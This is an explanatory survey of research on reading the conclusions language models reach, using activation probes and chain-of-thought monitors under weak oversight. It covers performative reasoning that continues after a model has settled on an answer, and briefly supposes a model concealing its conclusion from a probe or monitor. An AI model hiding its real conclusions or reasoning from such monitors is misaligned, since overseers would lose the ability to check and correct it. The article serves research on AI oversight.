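# Activation probes and reasoning transcripts as ways to read the judgments a model computes

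## What is a computed judgment, and what are the two ways to read it?

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can answer some questions immediately from stored knowledge, which is what training left in their weights. They can answer others only by working through a series of steps when asked, and a conclusion reached this way is called a computed judgment. Computed judgments can be hard to oversee because models now reach some of them on questions that the people in charge could not have solved. A person or smaller model that must judge answers it could not have produced is called a weak overseer.

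A weak overseer can look for a model's judgments in two places. The first is the model's activations, the large arrays of numbers it computes as it runs. A small trained classifier called a probe can use them to predict what the model has concluded. The second is the transcript, or chain of thought, which is the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. A person or another model can read it.

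### Recalling and working out

Almost anyone can answer "Is 7 prime?" from memory, but "Is 3,599 prime?" usually takes work. One method is to divide by each of the seventeen primes up to the square root, which is just under 60. The first sixteen leave a remainder, but the last, 59, divides the number exactly, since 3,599 = 59 × 61. Someone who notices that 3,599 is 60² − 1 can get there faster, because that equals (60 − 1)(60 + 1). Both methods give the answer only at the end, so a solver who stops dividing at 53 will wrongly call the number prime, even though all sixteen divisions were done correctly.

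An overseer who would never have found the factors of 3,599 can still check them by multiplying 59 by 61. Much of the hope for weak oversight depends on checking being easier than finding, but here it is easier only when the number is composite. For 3,607, which is prime, the model has no such pair of factors to give, and an overseer who wants to be sure has to repeat the seventeen divisions.

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, gave questions of this kind to the GPT-4 and ChatGPT of the time, using 500 primes between 1,000 and 20,000. Both models nearly always answered "yes" or "no" first and justified it afterwards. GPT-4 got 374 wrong and ChatGPT got 339 wrong. When the prompt also told them to think step by step, GPT-4's errors fell to 37 and ChatGPT's to 2. A shift towards answering "yes" is unlikely to explain the improvement. It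 could have done so on these questions, because every number was prime, but GPT-4's errors also fell from 442 to 21 on 500 questions about flight connections where the right answer was always "no".

The same experiment tested whether models could recognize their own false claims. A model that wrongly denied that a number was prime usually offered a false factorization, such as 13 × 745 for 9,677. When asked about the factors in a new session, GPT-4 rejected its own claim in 346 of 374 cases, but ChatGPT did so in only 125 of 339. Checking an answer may be easier than finding one and still be too hard for a particular checker.

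Theory gives a reason to expect that a model needs steps to test whether a number is prime. Zhang and colleagues cite a result that a transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, can solve only highly parallel problems while producing a single token. Primality testing is not one of these problems if standard conjectures in complexity theory hold. The result applies to inputs above some level of difficulty, and four-digit numbers may well be below that level for a large model. A model could also recall "59 × 61 = 3,599" if the equation appeared often enough in its training data. So whether a judgment is computed depends on the model as well as the question.

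### Tokens and activations

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For each token in the text so far, the network holds a vector (a list of numbers, typically thousands of them) and passes it up through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the vector. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write the update at layer ℓ as

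h(ℓ) = h(ℓ − 1) + attention(ℓ) + feed-forward(ℓ)

The attention term brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward term transforms what is already at that position. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again. The vectors h are the activations, and a model with 60 layers produces 120,000 of them when it writes 2,000 tokens.

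Activations can hold information well before it is in the form the model uses for output. Lombardo and colleagues trained a small correction for each layer that translates its vectors into next-token predictions. In two models with 32 billion parameters, the token the model eventually favoured already ranked first at layer one about 20 percent of the time, out of a vocabulary of roughly 100,000. Without the correction, the model's own final readout recovered almost nothing until the late layers, so reading the earlier vectors requires a learned translation.

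Information in this design moves up through the layers and sideways to later tokens. It returns to the lower layers only through the written text, when a token chosen at the top is fed in at the bottom on the next run. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) concludes that any sufficiently long chain of serial steps has to pass through the transcript, which the model uses as working memory. The paper distinguishes this necessity from a propensity to think out loud, where the model writes down reasoning it could have done without writing. An overseer can rely more on the transcript when writing is necessary, because the model cannot solve the task without it. Even then, other relevant reasoning may stay unwritten.

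### Where transcripts come from

A typical early transcript appears in *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023). The user asks the model to decide step by step whether 9,241 is prime. The model takes the square root, 96.1, as the largest divisor it needs to try. It then divides by one prime after another, getting about 1,319.29 for 7 and about 840.09 for 11, and eventually answers yes. An overseer with a calculator can check each line.

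Reasoning models write reasoning transcripts without being asked, because doing so earned more reward in training. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes this process. For its first model, R1-Zero, the company took a pretrained language model and instructed it to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The model attempted problems in mathematics, coding and logic. A simple program rewarded correct final answers and proper use of the tags, with equal weight, and nothing scored the content of the reasoning.

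Training compares 16 responses that the model writes to the same question. Each response's score is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a correct response gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets 0, and 4 of the 16 are correct. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct response scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes each high-scoring response more likely as a whole, so a muddled transcript that happens to end in the right answer gains as much as a sound one.

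During this training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its responses grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens and included more checking and backtracking. They were also hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek-AI added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance.

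Korbak and colleagues see an advantage in rewarding only the answer. If the transcript isn't graded, training doesn't specifically favor transcripts that look good, so the transcript may show things that the model has learned to keep out of its final output. Real training runs don't always reward only the answer. In the last stage of R1's training, a reward model for harmlessness scored the whole response, including the reasoning.

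### Probes and monitors

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear probe as a tool for studying what each layer of a network contributes. It takes an activation vector x, multiplies each entry by a learned weight, adds the results together with a constant b, and squeezes the sum into a number between 0 and 1:

p = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

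Suppose an activation has just three entries, x = (0.8, −1.2, 0.5), and the probe has weights w = (2, −1, 0.4) and b = −1. The sum is 1.6 + 1.2 + 0.2 − 1 = 2, which the logistic function σ turns into 0.88. If the probe is meant to detect the conclusion "prime", it assigns that conclusion a probability of 88 percent.

Training a probe requires a set of texts, a label of 0 or 1 for each, and the model's activations while processing them. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using activations from one layer in the middle of the network. They adjusted w and b to minimize cross-entropy, a penalty that increases with the probability the probe assigns to the wrong label. For a long text, the simplest probe averages its score over all tokens, while an attention probe learns how much weight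 to give each token. After training, a threshold converts the score into a label of 0 or 1.

Probes need little extra computation, since the model has already computed the activations. Kramár and colleagues trained probes that performed as well as language models prompted to do the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. But they found that probes trained on short texts generalized poorly to long ones, so such probes may be unreliable on a transcript of several thousand tokens.

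A probe learns whatever separates the labels, which may not be what its designer intended. For example, six in ten whole numbers end in an even digit or a 5, and any such number above 5 is composite. A probe trained on random primes and composites could therefore score well by detecting the last digit, but it would not help with 3,599, which is 59 × 61. A weak overseer may also be unable to supply correct labels.

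The other channel is read by a transcript monitor, a model or person that judges from the written reasoning what the reasoning model has concluded or is doing. Korbak and colleagues envisage an automated system that flags suspicious behaviour so that someone can block or review it. A monitor can also do the narrower task of reporting the conclusion. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a language model the opening part of a transcript and asked which multiple-choice answer, if any, the reasoning model had settled on. They let the monitor reply "N/A" to discourage it from solving the problem itself, which would have measured its own ability. A weak monitor could hardly solve a hard problem itself, but it can read "59 × 61 = 3,599, so the number is composite" and check the multiplication. Tests of faithfulness address the separate question of whether those lines actually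 produced the answer.

### Weak supervision and what it brings out

Experiments on weak oversight began with stored knowledge. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, let a small model stand in for the human. They trained it on correct labels and had it label new examples, mistakes included. Next they trained a much larger model on those flawed labels. Finally they trained the larger model on correct labels, to see how well it could do. Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

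(student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60 percent, the student 75 and the ceiling 90, the student has recovered half the gap.

Student models nearly always outperformed their supervisors. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was at the level of GPT-2, a far smaller model. It recovered nearly 80 percent when an extra training term reinforced its own predictions. On chess puzzles, the smallest supervisors produced almost no gain. Students also did poorly at predicting which chatbot reply people would prefer, recovering about 10 percent of the gap.

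A student model can outperform its supervisor without learning anything new. Burns and colleagues say the supervisor's job is to "elicit what the strong model already knows", and some of their results fit this reading. For the largest models, five worked examples in the prompt did about as well as fine-tuning on many tasks, so the ability was already easy to draw out. They also warn that the training text probably contained many of the tasks in some form, which would make the knowledge artificially easy to elicit. To address this, they ran a small test with image models in which the student had never seen a classification label, and the student still clearly outperformed its supervisor.

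Later work has strengthened the case for elicitation. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on 154 saved stages of one model's pretraining and 317 of another's. Only students from later stages beat their supervisors. On one dataset, the accuracy of a linear probe on each saved stage accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in the student's eventual performance. The weak labels seem to have worked when a probe could already read the concept in the model. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) proves a version of this for a simple two-layer network, showing that weak labels are enough to find the relevant feature if pretraining has narrowed it down to a small region. *A transfer learning framework for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues,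 2025) also derives the gain from latent knowledge. These proofs show that elicitation can be enough to produce a gain, but not how much of the measured gain it explains.

Yao and colleagues tested judgments of harmlessness and helpfulness, and left mathematical reasoning and code for future work. A model can represent the rudeness of a reply as soon as it has read it, but when it has just read "Is 3,599 prime?", it may not yet have a verdict to elicit. It has to work out the answer using a method stored in its weights, and it reaches a verdict at some point in the transcript. An overseer therefore has to ask when the verdict appears and whether it appears in the activations or the transcript. The quality of the reasoning steps also matters. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained models to reason from scarce data, noisy rewards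 or stand-in rewards. They could predict success from how well a model's intermediate steps supported its answer before that training began.

### Answer, belief and truth

An overseer who wants to "read the model's judgment" may want to know what the model will answer, what it takes to be true, or what is true. When a model is asked whether 3599 is prime, all three agree if it finds the factors 59 and 61 and answers "composite". If it stops testing divisors at 53 and answers "prime", the answer matches what the model takes to be true, but both are wrong. If it finds the factors and answers "prime" anyway, the answer is false even though the model has correctly judged the number composite.

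*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) builds on these distinctions to test honesty in language models. It defines honesty as a match between a model's statement and its belief, and accuracy as a match between that belief and the facts. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of a football linesman whose paranoia makes him believe in a bribe that does not exist. His call matches that belief, so he is honest even though the call is false.

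"Belief" can describe how a model behaves without implying an inner life. In *The MASK Benchmark*, a model that believes Paris is the capital of France gives that answer when asked and also relies on it in related situations. By that standard, a model that takes 3,599 to be composite should also simplify 3,599/61 to 59. Sometimes a model may have no stable belief. Halfway through the divisions, for example, it may have no view on whether 3,599 is composite. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that researchers often cannot tell what, if anything, a model assesses to be true, and that honesty then has no workable definition.

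The labels decide which of the three a probe learns to predict. Boppana and colleagues trained theirs on the model's own final answers and call the result the model's "belief". That is reasonable for exam questions, where the model has no evident motive to give an answer that differs from its conclusion. If a model did conceal its conclusion, a probe trained this way would learn to predict the false answer it stated instead.

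### Scoring a probe or a monitor

Studies in this field often use two measures, AUROC and F1. AUROC is the chance that a classifier gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one, so random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1. F1 is calculated from yes-or-no verdicts, which come from applying a threshold to the scores. It combines precision (the share of flagged cases that are truly positive) with recall (the share of positive cases that the classifier flags): F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

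Here are six invented cases, with "prime" as the positive class. The model has made one mistake, on 3,599.

| Number | Correct answer | Model's final answer | Probe's score for "prime" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,607 | prime | prime | 0.95 |
| 3,613 | prime | prime | 0.80 |
| 3,599 | composite | prime | 0.70 |
| 3,617 | prime | prime | 0.60 |
| 3,601 | composite | composite | 0.40 |
| 3,603 | composite | composite | 0.10 |

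The probe predicts the model's answers perfectly. It scores all four numbers that the model calls prime above the two that the model calls composite, so its AUROC is 1. Against the correct answers, its AUROC is 0.89. Three of the numbers are prime and three are composite, which makes nine pairs, and the probe scores the prime higher in eight of them. In the ninth, it scores the composite 3,599 above the prime 3,617. Only the labels differ between the two calculations, so a published AUROC is hard to interpret without knowing whether the labels were the model's answers or the correct ones.

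F1 also depends on the threshold. A threshold of 0.5 flags four numbers, three of them prime. Measured against the correct answers, precision is 0.75, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.86. A threshold of 0.9 flags only the number 3,607, and F1 drops to 0.5, while AUROC doesn't change. F1 depends on the mix of cases too. With ten times as many composites, scored in the same proportions, the 0.5 threshold would give an F1 of about 0.38, and AUROC would again stay the same.

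This complicates comparisons between the two channels. A probe always gives a score, but a monitor often gives only a yes or no. Those answers are enough to compute F1, but they rank cases at only two levels. A monitor that misses few cases can therefore have a lower AUROC than a probe simply because no one prompted it for a confidence score.

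## When in the reasoning does the conclusion become readable in the activations?

When a model can recall an answer, a probe can often read it before the model has written any reasoning. An answer the model has to work out usually becomes readable later, sometimes within a single sentence near the middle of the transcript. In both cases, the model may keep writing what looks like deliberation long after that point.

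### Reading one prefix after another

To find out when a conclusion becomes readable in the activations, researchers cut a finished transcript into steps, usually sentences or paragraphs. A prefix is everything from the start of the transcript to the end of a given step. Suppose a model tests whether 3,599 is prime by dividing it by the seventeen primes up to 59, and writes one line for each division. The transcript has seventeen prefixes, each one line longer than the last. Applying a probe to the activations for each prefix gives seventeen probabilities for "composite", and a plot of them shows when the conclusion became readable.

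Boppana and colleagues trained such a probe by cutting each training transcript at random points and labelling every prefix with the model's eventual answer. The random cuts keep the probe from relying on the closing lines, where the model tends to state its answer. But the model may not have reached that answer by the end of an early prefix, so the probe learns to predict later answers as well as to detect ones the model has already reached. If the probe gives "composite" a probability of 70 percent after the first division, the model may already favour that answer, or the probe may have learned only that the model ends up calling most numbers of this kind composite.

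Their attention probe computes

z = W_v H · softmax(W_q H)

H holds the activations of one layer, with a column for each token so far. W_q is a single learned row of weights that gives each token a relevance score, and a softmax turns those scores into positive weights that add up to 1. W_v has one row for each possible answer and scores how strongly each token supports that answer. The result, z, contains a weighted total for each answer, and a second softmax converts these totals into probabilities.

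If a transcript has three tokens with relevance scores of 0, 0 and 3, softmax gives them weights of about 0.045, 0.045 and 0.91. If the first two tokens each favour "prime" by 1 point and the third favours "composite" by 4, the weighted total favours "composite" by 3.5 points, or a probability of 97 percent. A plain average would favour it by only 0.67 points, or 66 percent. A plain average would dilute the evidence much more in a transcript of several thousand tokens, where perhaps a few dozen indicate the verdict.

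A linear probe that reads one token at a time does only slightly better than chance on long transcripts. For DeepSeek-R1, the best one matched the model's final answer 31.85 percent of the time, averaged over all positions in the transcript, compared with 25 percent for random guessing among four options. The best attention probe reached 87.98 percent. The likely reason for the gap is that the network doesn't have to represent the answer at every position. Most tokens in a long transcript are ordinary words or digits in a calculation. When the conclusion is required at a later token, the model's own attention can retrieve it from the few positions that hold it, and an attention probe can learn to use those positions too.

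The 87.98 percent slightly overstates the probe's accuracy, because it is the best test result across all layers and nine training settings. Boppana and colleagues also trained a second probe on random labels to rule out that the first was solving the questions itself. The second probe scored 28.24 percent, but this proves little, since no probe trained on random labels could do well on new questions. The first probe's simplicity is better evidence, because with four options it has only five rows of weights applied to a single layer, which is hardly enough to solve chemistry questions.

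### Three readings of the same prefix

In the main experiment, two open-weight reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (120 billion), answered four-option multiple-choice questions from two sets. MMLU-Redux is a corrected version of a broad exam in 57 subjects, and most of its questions test recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics that tend to need several steps of reasoning. Boppana and colleagues trained the probes only on MMLU-Redux, then tested them on 528 other questions from that set and 157 from GPQA-Diamond.

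The study compared three ways of predicting the final answer from each prefix. The first was the attention probe. The second was forced answering, which inserts the marker that ends the reasoning and then the opening of an answer, and compares the probabilities the model gives to A, B, C and D as the next token. The third was a transcript monitor, Gemini-2.5-Flash, which was instructed not to take discussion of an option as a preference for it, and to reply "N/A" until the text showed a clear direction.

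Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the probe or the forced answer is already accurate and nearly certain, but the monitor cannot yet predict the model's answer from the text. On one history question, the probe assigned option B a probability above 90 percent before R1 had begun to reason. R1 then wrote that it needed to "recall the term" and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same. In a web summary of the work, they point out that "performative" isn't an accusation of deceit. Training rewarded correct answers, and that reward did not require a model to state its answer as soon as it had one.

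On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering predicted both models' answers well from the start, and the monitor reached similar accuracy later. On GPQA, all three methods began close to chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues quantified the difference by plotting each method's accuracy against position in the transcript and measuring how much the slopes differed on average.

| Model and questions | Gap in slopes, probe and monitor | Gap in slopes, forced answer and monitor |
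|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

If the probe's accuracy rises from 0.85 to 0.95 over a transcript while the monitor's rises from 0.35 to 0.95, the slopes are 0.10 and 0.60, and the gap is 0.50. A large gap means the probe could read the answer much earlier than the monitor could. A gap near zero means only that the two accuracies rise at about the same rate, so the probe could still be more accurate throughout. On GPQA, the probe did stay somewhat more accurate. At the start of R1's reasoning, the probe and the forced answer both missed the eventual answer on about 40 percent of GPQA questions. Independent random guesses would both miss on 56 percent, so the activations already held a little information about the answer.

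The probe has a large early lead when the models mostly recall the answer. When they have to compute it, the lead hardly changes over the transcript for R1, and for GPT-OSS it is about half as large as on MMLU-Redux. An overseer who wants to learn a computed judgment early should expect less from a probe than the MMLU-Redux figures suggest.

The set-up could distort this comparison in two ways. The monitor had instructions to be cautious, and an "N/A" can never match the final answer, so some of its early deficit comes from the prompt. A less cautious monitor would probably have narrowed the gap on MMLU. On GPQA, a better probe might have shown a larger lead, because the probes were not initially trained on GPQA questions and matched the final answer only 68 percent of the time for R1 and 51 percent for GPT-OSS. But fine-tuning on 19 GPQA questions hardly changed the accuracy, and forced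 answering, which needs no training, gave nearly the same gaps.

The answer seems to become readable later in smaller models, as it does on harder questions. DeepSeek also released smaller models distilled from R1, which were trained on its outputs. On MMLU-Redux, the best probe's average accuracy was 55 percent for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 64 percent at 7 billion, 72 percent at 14 billion and 73 percent at 32 billion, compared with 88 percent for R1. The smallest model's answer was almost unreadable until the second half of its reasoning. A plausible explanation is that small models store less knowledge, so they must compute answers that R1 can recall. The evidence for a smooth trend is weaker than these numbers suggest, because probe training failed for most layers of the 14-billion model and was unstable at 32 billion.

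For the small 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions, the accuracy of forced answering fell in the second half of the reasoning, while the probe's did not. This may be because interrupting a model mid-calculation pushes it to give the answer its current line of reasoning suggests, even when it would have reached a different one by finishing.

### Answers that the model has to compute

A four-option exam is a narrow test of computed judgments because the probe only has to pick a letter. It could not output an open-ended result such as "59 × 61". Averaging over many questions also hides how a single conclusion forms. If the answer becomes readable suddenly, but at a different point in each transcript, the average still rises gradually.

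Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, dealt with both problems. They used forced answering on GPQA and on competition mathematics and logic puzzles with open-ended answers, and followed individual transcripts from three models of 14 to 26 billion parameters. They dropped every transcript where the model could answer correctly without reasoning, or where reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. The remaining sample consists almost entirely of computed judgments, but it excludes most of the cases where reasoning led the model to a wrong answer.

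After each sentence of reasoning, they made the model answer and recorded its confidence in that answer. They counted the model as committed once its confidence passed the midpoint between its confidence with no reasoning and its confidence with all of the reasoning. If those values are 0.2 and 0.9, for example, the threshold is 0.55. A step below the threshold is a "no-guess". A step above it is a "final-guess" if the forced answer matches the model's eventual answer, and a "mid-guess" if it doesn't. The commitment boundary is the sentence that produces the largest single rise in confidence.

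In transcripts from the 20-billion-parameter version of GPT-OSS, confidence stayed mostly near its starting or final level. Across 3,119 transcripts, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. One would expect this pattern from a search like the one for the factors of 3,599, where dividing by 53 leaves the question open and dividing by 59 settles it. Other transcripts went through one or more intermediate guesses, and on competition mathematics these averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for those without such guesses.

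Google's Gemma 4 often reached the boundary after only 13 to 23 percent of its tokens, and GPT-OSS after 43 to 68 percent. Scalena and colleagues conclude that the model family affects the position of the boundary more than the difficulty of the task does, which seems to contradict the results on MMLU and GPQA. The two findings may be compatible, because removing the questions that a model could answer at once also removes the easiest cases, where recall makes the probe's lead largest. Among the remaining questions, much of the variation could come from how long a model keeps writing after it has settled on an answer.

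To test whether the text after the boundary matters, Scalena and colleagues changed some of the numbers in transcripts by up to 5. When they altered 20 percent of the numbers before the boundary and forced an answer there, the answer stayed the same in 61 percent of runs. When they altered 20 percent of the numbers after it, the answer stayed the same in 95 percent. With half of the numbers altered, the figures were 27 and 72 percent. Since 28 percent of answers changed in that last case, it is too strong to call the later text epiphenomenal, as they do, meaning that it has no effect on the answer. The original text may well have been redundant, because wrong numbers can mislead a model even where the right ones had added nothing. But the answer could still change after the boundary, because the model keeps using its own text until it answers.

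Forcing an answer after every sentence takes a lot of compute, so they also trained an attention probe on competition mathematics to recognize the three stages from activations. It worked fairly well on the other tasks. For GPT-OSS, it detected the boundary within two sentences in 92 percent of transcripts on the mathematics set and in 69 to 97 percent on the others. For Gemma, it did so in 62 percent on the mathematics set, where it missed a quarter of boundaries altogether, and in at least 98 percent on the others. For Qwen3, the third model, it detected the boundary too early in up to 21 percent of transcripts on one of the other sets.

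This probe detects that the model has settled on an answer, but not which answer. It can therefore be used on questions with any form of answer, since an overseer can wait for the signal and then force the model to state its conclusion. *Drop the Act* (2026) uses a related probe that scores reasoning steps as performative or not. Its AUROC on held-out examples ranged from 0.924 on grade-school mathematics to 0.991 on MMLU-Redux, so a probe can also identify performative steps on tasks that require calculation.

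In a wider survey, *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested nine open models on seven benchmarks. For their main measure, they applied each model's own final readout, rather than a trained probe, to its activations after every step and checked whether the correct answer had a probability above 0.3. They also checked whether the correct answer had appeared anywhere in the text so far. The two checks agreed on 61.9 percent of steps on average. Agreement ranged from 92 percent for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 on MMLU-Pro, a test that relies heavily on knowledge, to 4 percent for a Qwen model on ProsQA, a planning task.

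Computed answers may not always emerge in the text and the activations together. On ProsQA, a task where reasoning helps a great deal, a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 got 98.3 percent of the answers right, but its text and activations agreed on only a third of its steps. In one example, the answer read from the activations had settled by the first step, and the model kept reasoning in writing.

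The size of the disagreement is hard to interpret, though. Li and colleagues treat the text as having reached the answer once the answer's words appear, even if the model is only considering it, an inference that Gemini's instructions ruled out. A mismatch can therefore mean that the text is ahead of the internal reading. The internal reading also tracks only the correct answer, so a model confidently heading for a wrong one looks undecided. Their replacement test gives more direct evidence. They selected steps where the signals disagreed but the internal reading hardly moved, and swapped in other text. Final accuracy changed by only 0.2 percentage points, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more, which means that much of the text at the selected steps was not contributing to the answer.

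### Backtracking and changes of mind

Reasoning models often write "wait" or "let me reconsider". An overseer should ignore such phrases if they are just as common when the model's answer is already settled. Boppana and colleagues used Gemini to mark three kinds of inflection in the transcripts: backtracking, sudden realizations and reconsiderations. They then selected the responses where the probe's confidence stayed at 90 percent or higher throughout. For R1 on MMLU-Redux, 215 of 522 responses qualified.

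These high-confidence responses contained 0.020 inflections per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. For GPT-OSS, the rates were 0.053 and 0.096, respectively. High-confidence responses therefore had about half the rate of inflections, which is a weaker result than the claim in Boppana and colleagues' abstract that inflections occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large belief shifts. An easy question could also produce both high probe confidence and a smooth transcript without any direct link between the two. Still, a transcript with many reconsiderations is some evidence that the model was unsure.

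In one case, R1 was asked what a line of Python 3 would print, and its reasoning first leaned towards the answer that would have been right in Python 2. The difference between the versions came up at step 38, and the probe's top answer changed at about the same time.

Inflections in the text, such as a written "wait", do not consistently correspond to shifts in a model's belief, so an overseer can't use them to locate those shifts. Boppana and colleagues counted a belief shift whenever the probability of the leading answer changed by 20 percent between two steps, then looked for inflections in the next ten steps. For R1 on MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations were twice as common after a shift as in other stretches of text, but this pattern disappeared on GPQA. For GPT-OSS on MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations followed 59 percent of shifts, against 35 percent of stretches without one, but on GPQA they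 were less common after a shift. In some of GPT-OSS's results, inflections also seemed to come before shifts. Changing the window or the threshold altered the trends substantially.

### Confidence and stopping early

A probability is most useful if it is calibrated, meaning that predictions made with 90 percent confidence are right about 90 percent of the time. The R1 probes were well calibrated on MMLU-Redux and remained so on GPQA, but the GPT-OSS probes became overconfident on GPQA. An overseer therefore can't assume that calibration carries over to new kinds of questions.

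Once a calibrated probe's confidence passes a threshold, one can stop the reasoning and take the probe's prediction as the answer. Boppana and colleagues give different figures in different places for how many of R1's tokens this saves.

| Where the figure appears | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | up to 80% | up to 30% |
| Results section | 80%, stopping at 95% confidence | 40%, stopping at 80% confidence |
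| Web summary | 67.7%, stopping at 95% confidence | 33.4%, stopping at 95% confidence |

The different thresholds can explain the spread on GPQA, since a lower threshold stops the reasoning sooner, but not the difference on MMLU-Redux. There, the results section and the web summary use the same threshold, and in both R1 keeps about 97 percent of its original accuracy. In every version, stopping early saves much more on the questions that mostly test recall. On open-ended mathematics, it loses more accuracy for the tokens it saves. In one setting, Scalena and colleagues saved 39 percent of tokens but kept only 89 percent of the original accuracy. When they kept 98 percent, the saving fell to 26 percent.

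In these studies, a probe's confidence refers to which answer the model will give. A reading of 95 percent for B predicts that R1 will choose B, whether or not B is correct, so early stopping preserves accuracy only because R1 is usually right about such questions. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) also treats correctness as a separate question. It measures when a model's preference among a fixed set of answers becomes stable, using the model's own probabilities instead of a trained probe.

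### What the whole curve adds

Reading a probe at every token produces a curve, but most uses of probes keep only one point. Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, tested whether the rest of the curve is useful. For instance, two curves might both end at 0.6, one after rising steadily and the other after falling from 0.95, and this difference could indicate different behaviour.

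Their probes estimate whether a model's response will be harmful, or whether its solution to a mathematics problem will be wrong. For a single layer, the reading at token t is

u(t) = max over i ≤ t of φ(h(i)), and p(t) = σ(w · u(t) + b)

φ is a small network that turns each token's activations into a set of features, and u(t) holds the highest value each feature has reached so far. The full probe combines such readings from many layers. Keeping the maximum prevents a strong signal at one token from being lost among thousands of neutral ones. A probe that read each token separately gave an unstable curve that barely separated harmful from harmless responses. Probes that pooled over the text so far reached an average AUROC of 0.919.

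Chrabąszcz and colleagues then summarized each curve with several dozen statistics, such as its slope, its largest fall and the number of times it crossed its own mean. They trained a second classifier to predict the outcome from these statistics, and compared its predictions with those based on only the last point of the same curve.

For harmful responses, using the whole curve helped most when the last point alone did poorly. The tests covered 112 combinations of model, training data and test data. In the 34 where the last point had an AUROC below 0.70 (1 is perfect), using the whole curve raised it by 0.217 on average. There was less room for improvement where the last point already did well. A monitor that has to work on unfamiliar data would therefore benefit most, although the second classifier needs its own labelled examples.

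The gains in mathematics were smaller and less reliable. When Chrabąszcz and colleagues held out one type of problem at a time, the curve beat the last point in 38 of 49 cases, by 6.3 points on average. When they trained on one mathematics dataset and tested on another, the curve brought no gain for five of the seven models, but the two Gemma models gained 24.3 and 56.6 points on grade-school problems. A gain of 56.6 points is possible only if the last point had an AUROC below 0.44, which is worse than guessing. Such a probe ranks cases backwards, so some of the improvement may come from the second classifier learning to reverse the ranking.

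The informative features of the curve also differed between the two tasks. For harmful responses, the level at which the curve settled mattered most, and predictions improved as the classifier saw more of the transcript. For mathematical errors, the best predictors measured how much the curve fluctuated, and the classifier nearly reached its best performance after only the first 5 percent of the transcript. Few models will have worked out an answer by then, so the curve more likely reflects how hard the model finds the problem than a judgment about its answer.

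## Can a probe tell a correct conclusion from a mistaken one?

Probes can predict well above chance whether a model's answer will be right, sometimes before the model starts writing. But much of this success seems to come from detecting how hard the question is, and probes have done poorly at finding the step where a line of reasoning went wrong.

A probe trained on the model's own answers learns to predict those answers, whether they are right or wrong, so a probe for correctness needs different labels.

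### Labels for correctness

The simplest method labels every prefix of a transcript 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. This is easy but crude. If a model testing whether 3,599 is prime stops after dividing by 53 and answers "prime", all sixteen prefixes get a 0, although every division is correct.

Long transcripts often contain several proposed answers, and researchers can label each one separately. If a model first concludes that a number is prime, then rechecks and finds that 59 divides it, the transcript supplies both an incorrect answer (labeled 0) and a correct one (labeled 1) for the same question.

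Rollout labels measure how promising a prefix is. The researcher has the model continue from the prefix K times and records the share of continuations that end correctly:

p(t) = (Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y_K) / K, where Y is 1 for a correct ending and 0 for a wrong one

Suppose the model has just divided 3,599 by 53. In six of eight continuations it goes on to try 59 and answers "composite", and in two it stops too soon, so the label is 6/8 = 0.75. The model then writes that no prime up to the square root divides the number, and only one of eight new continuations rechecks this. The label drops to 0.125, which locates the mistake at that sentence, whereas final-answer labels would give both prefixes a 0.

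Rollout labels are noisy and take a lot of compute to produce. If a prefix has a true success rate of 20 percent, none of its eight continuations will end correctly about 17 percent of the time, and labelling a dozen prefixes this way takes 96 continuations. All these labels also require the correct answer, which a weak overseer may not have.

### Predicting success before and during the reasoning

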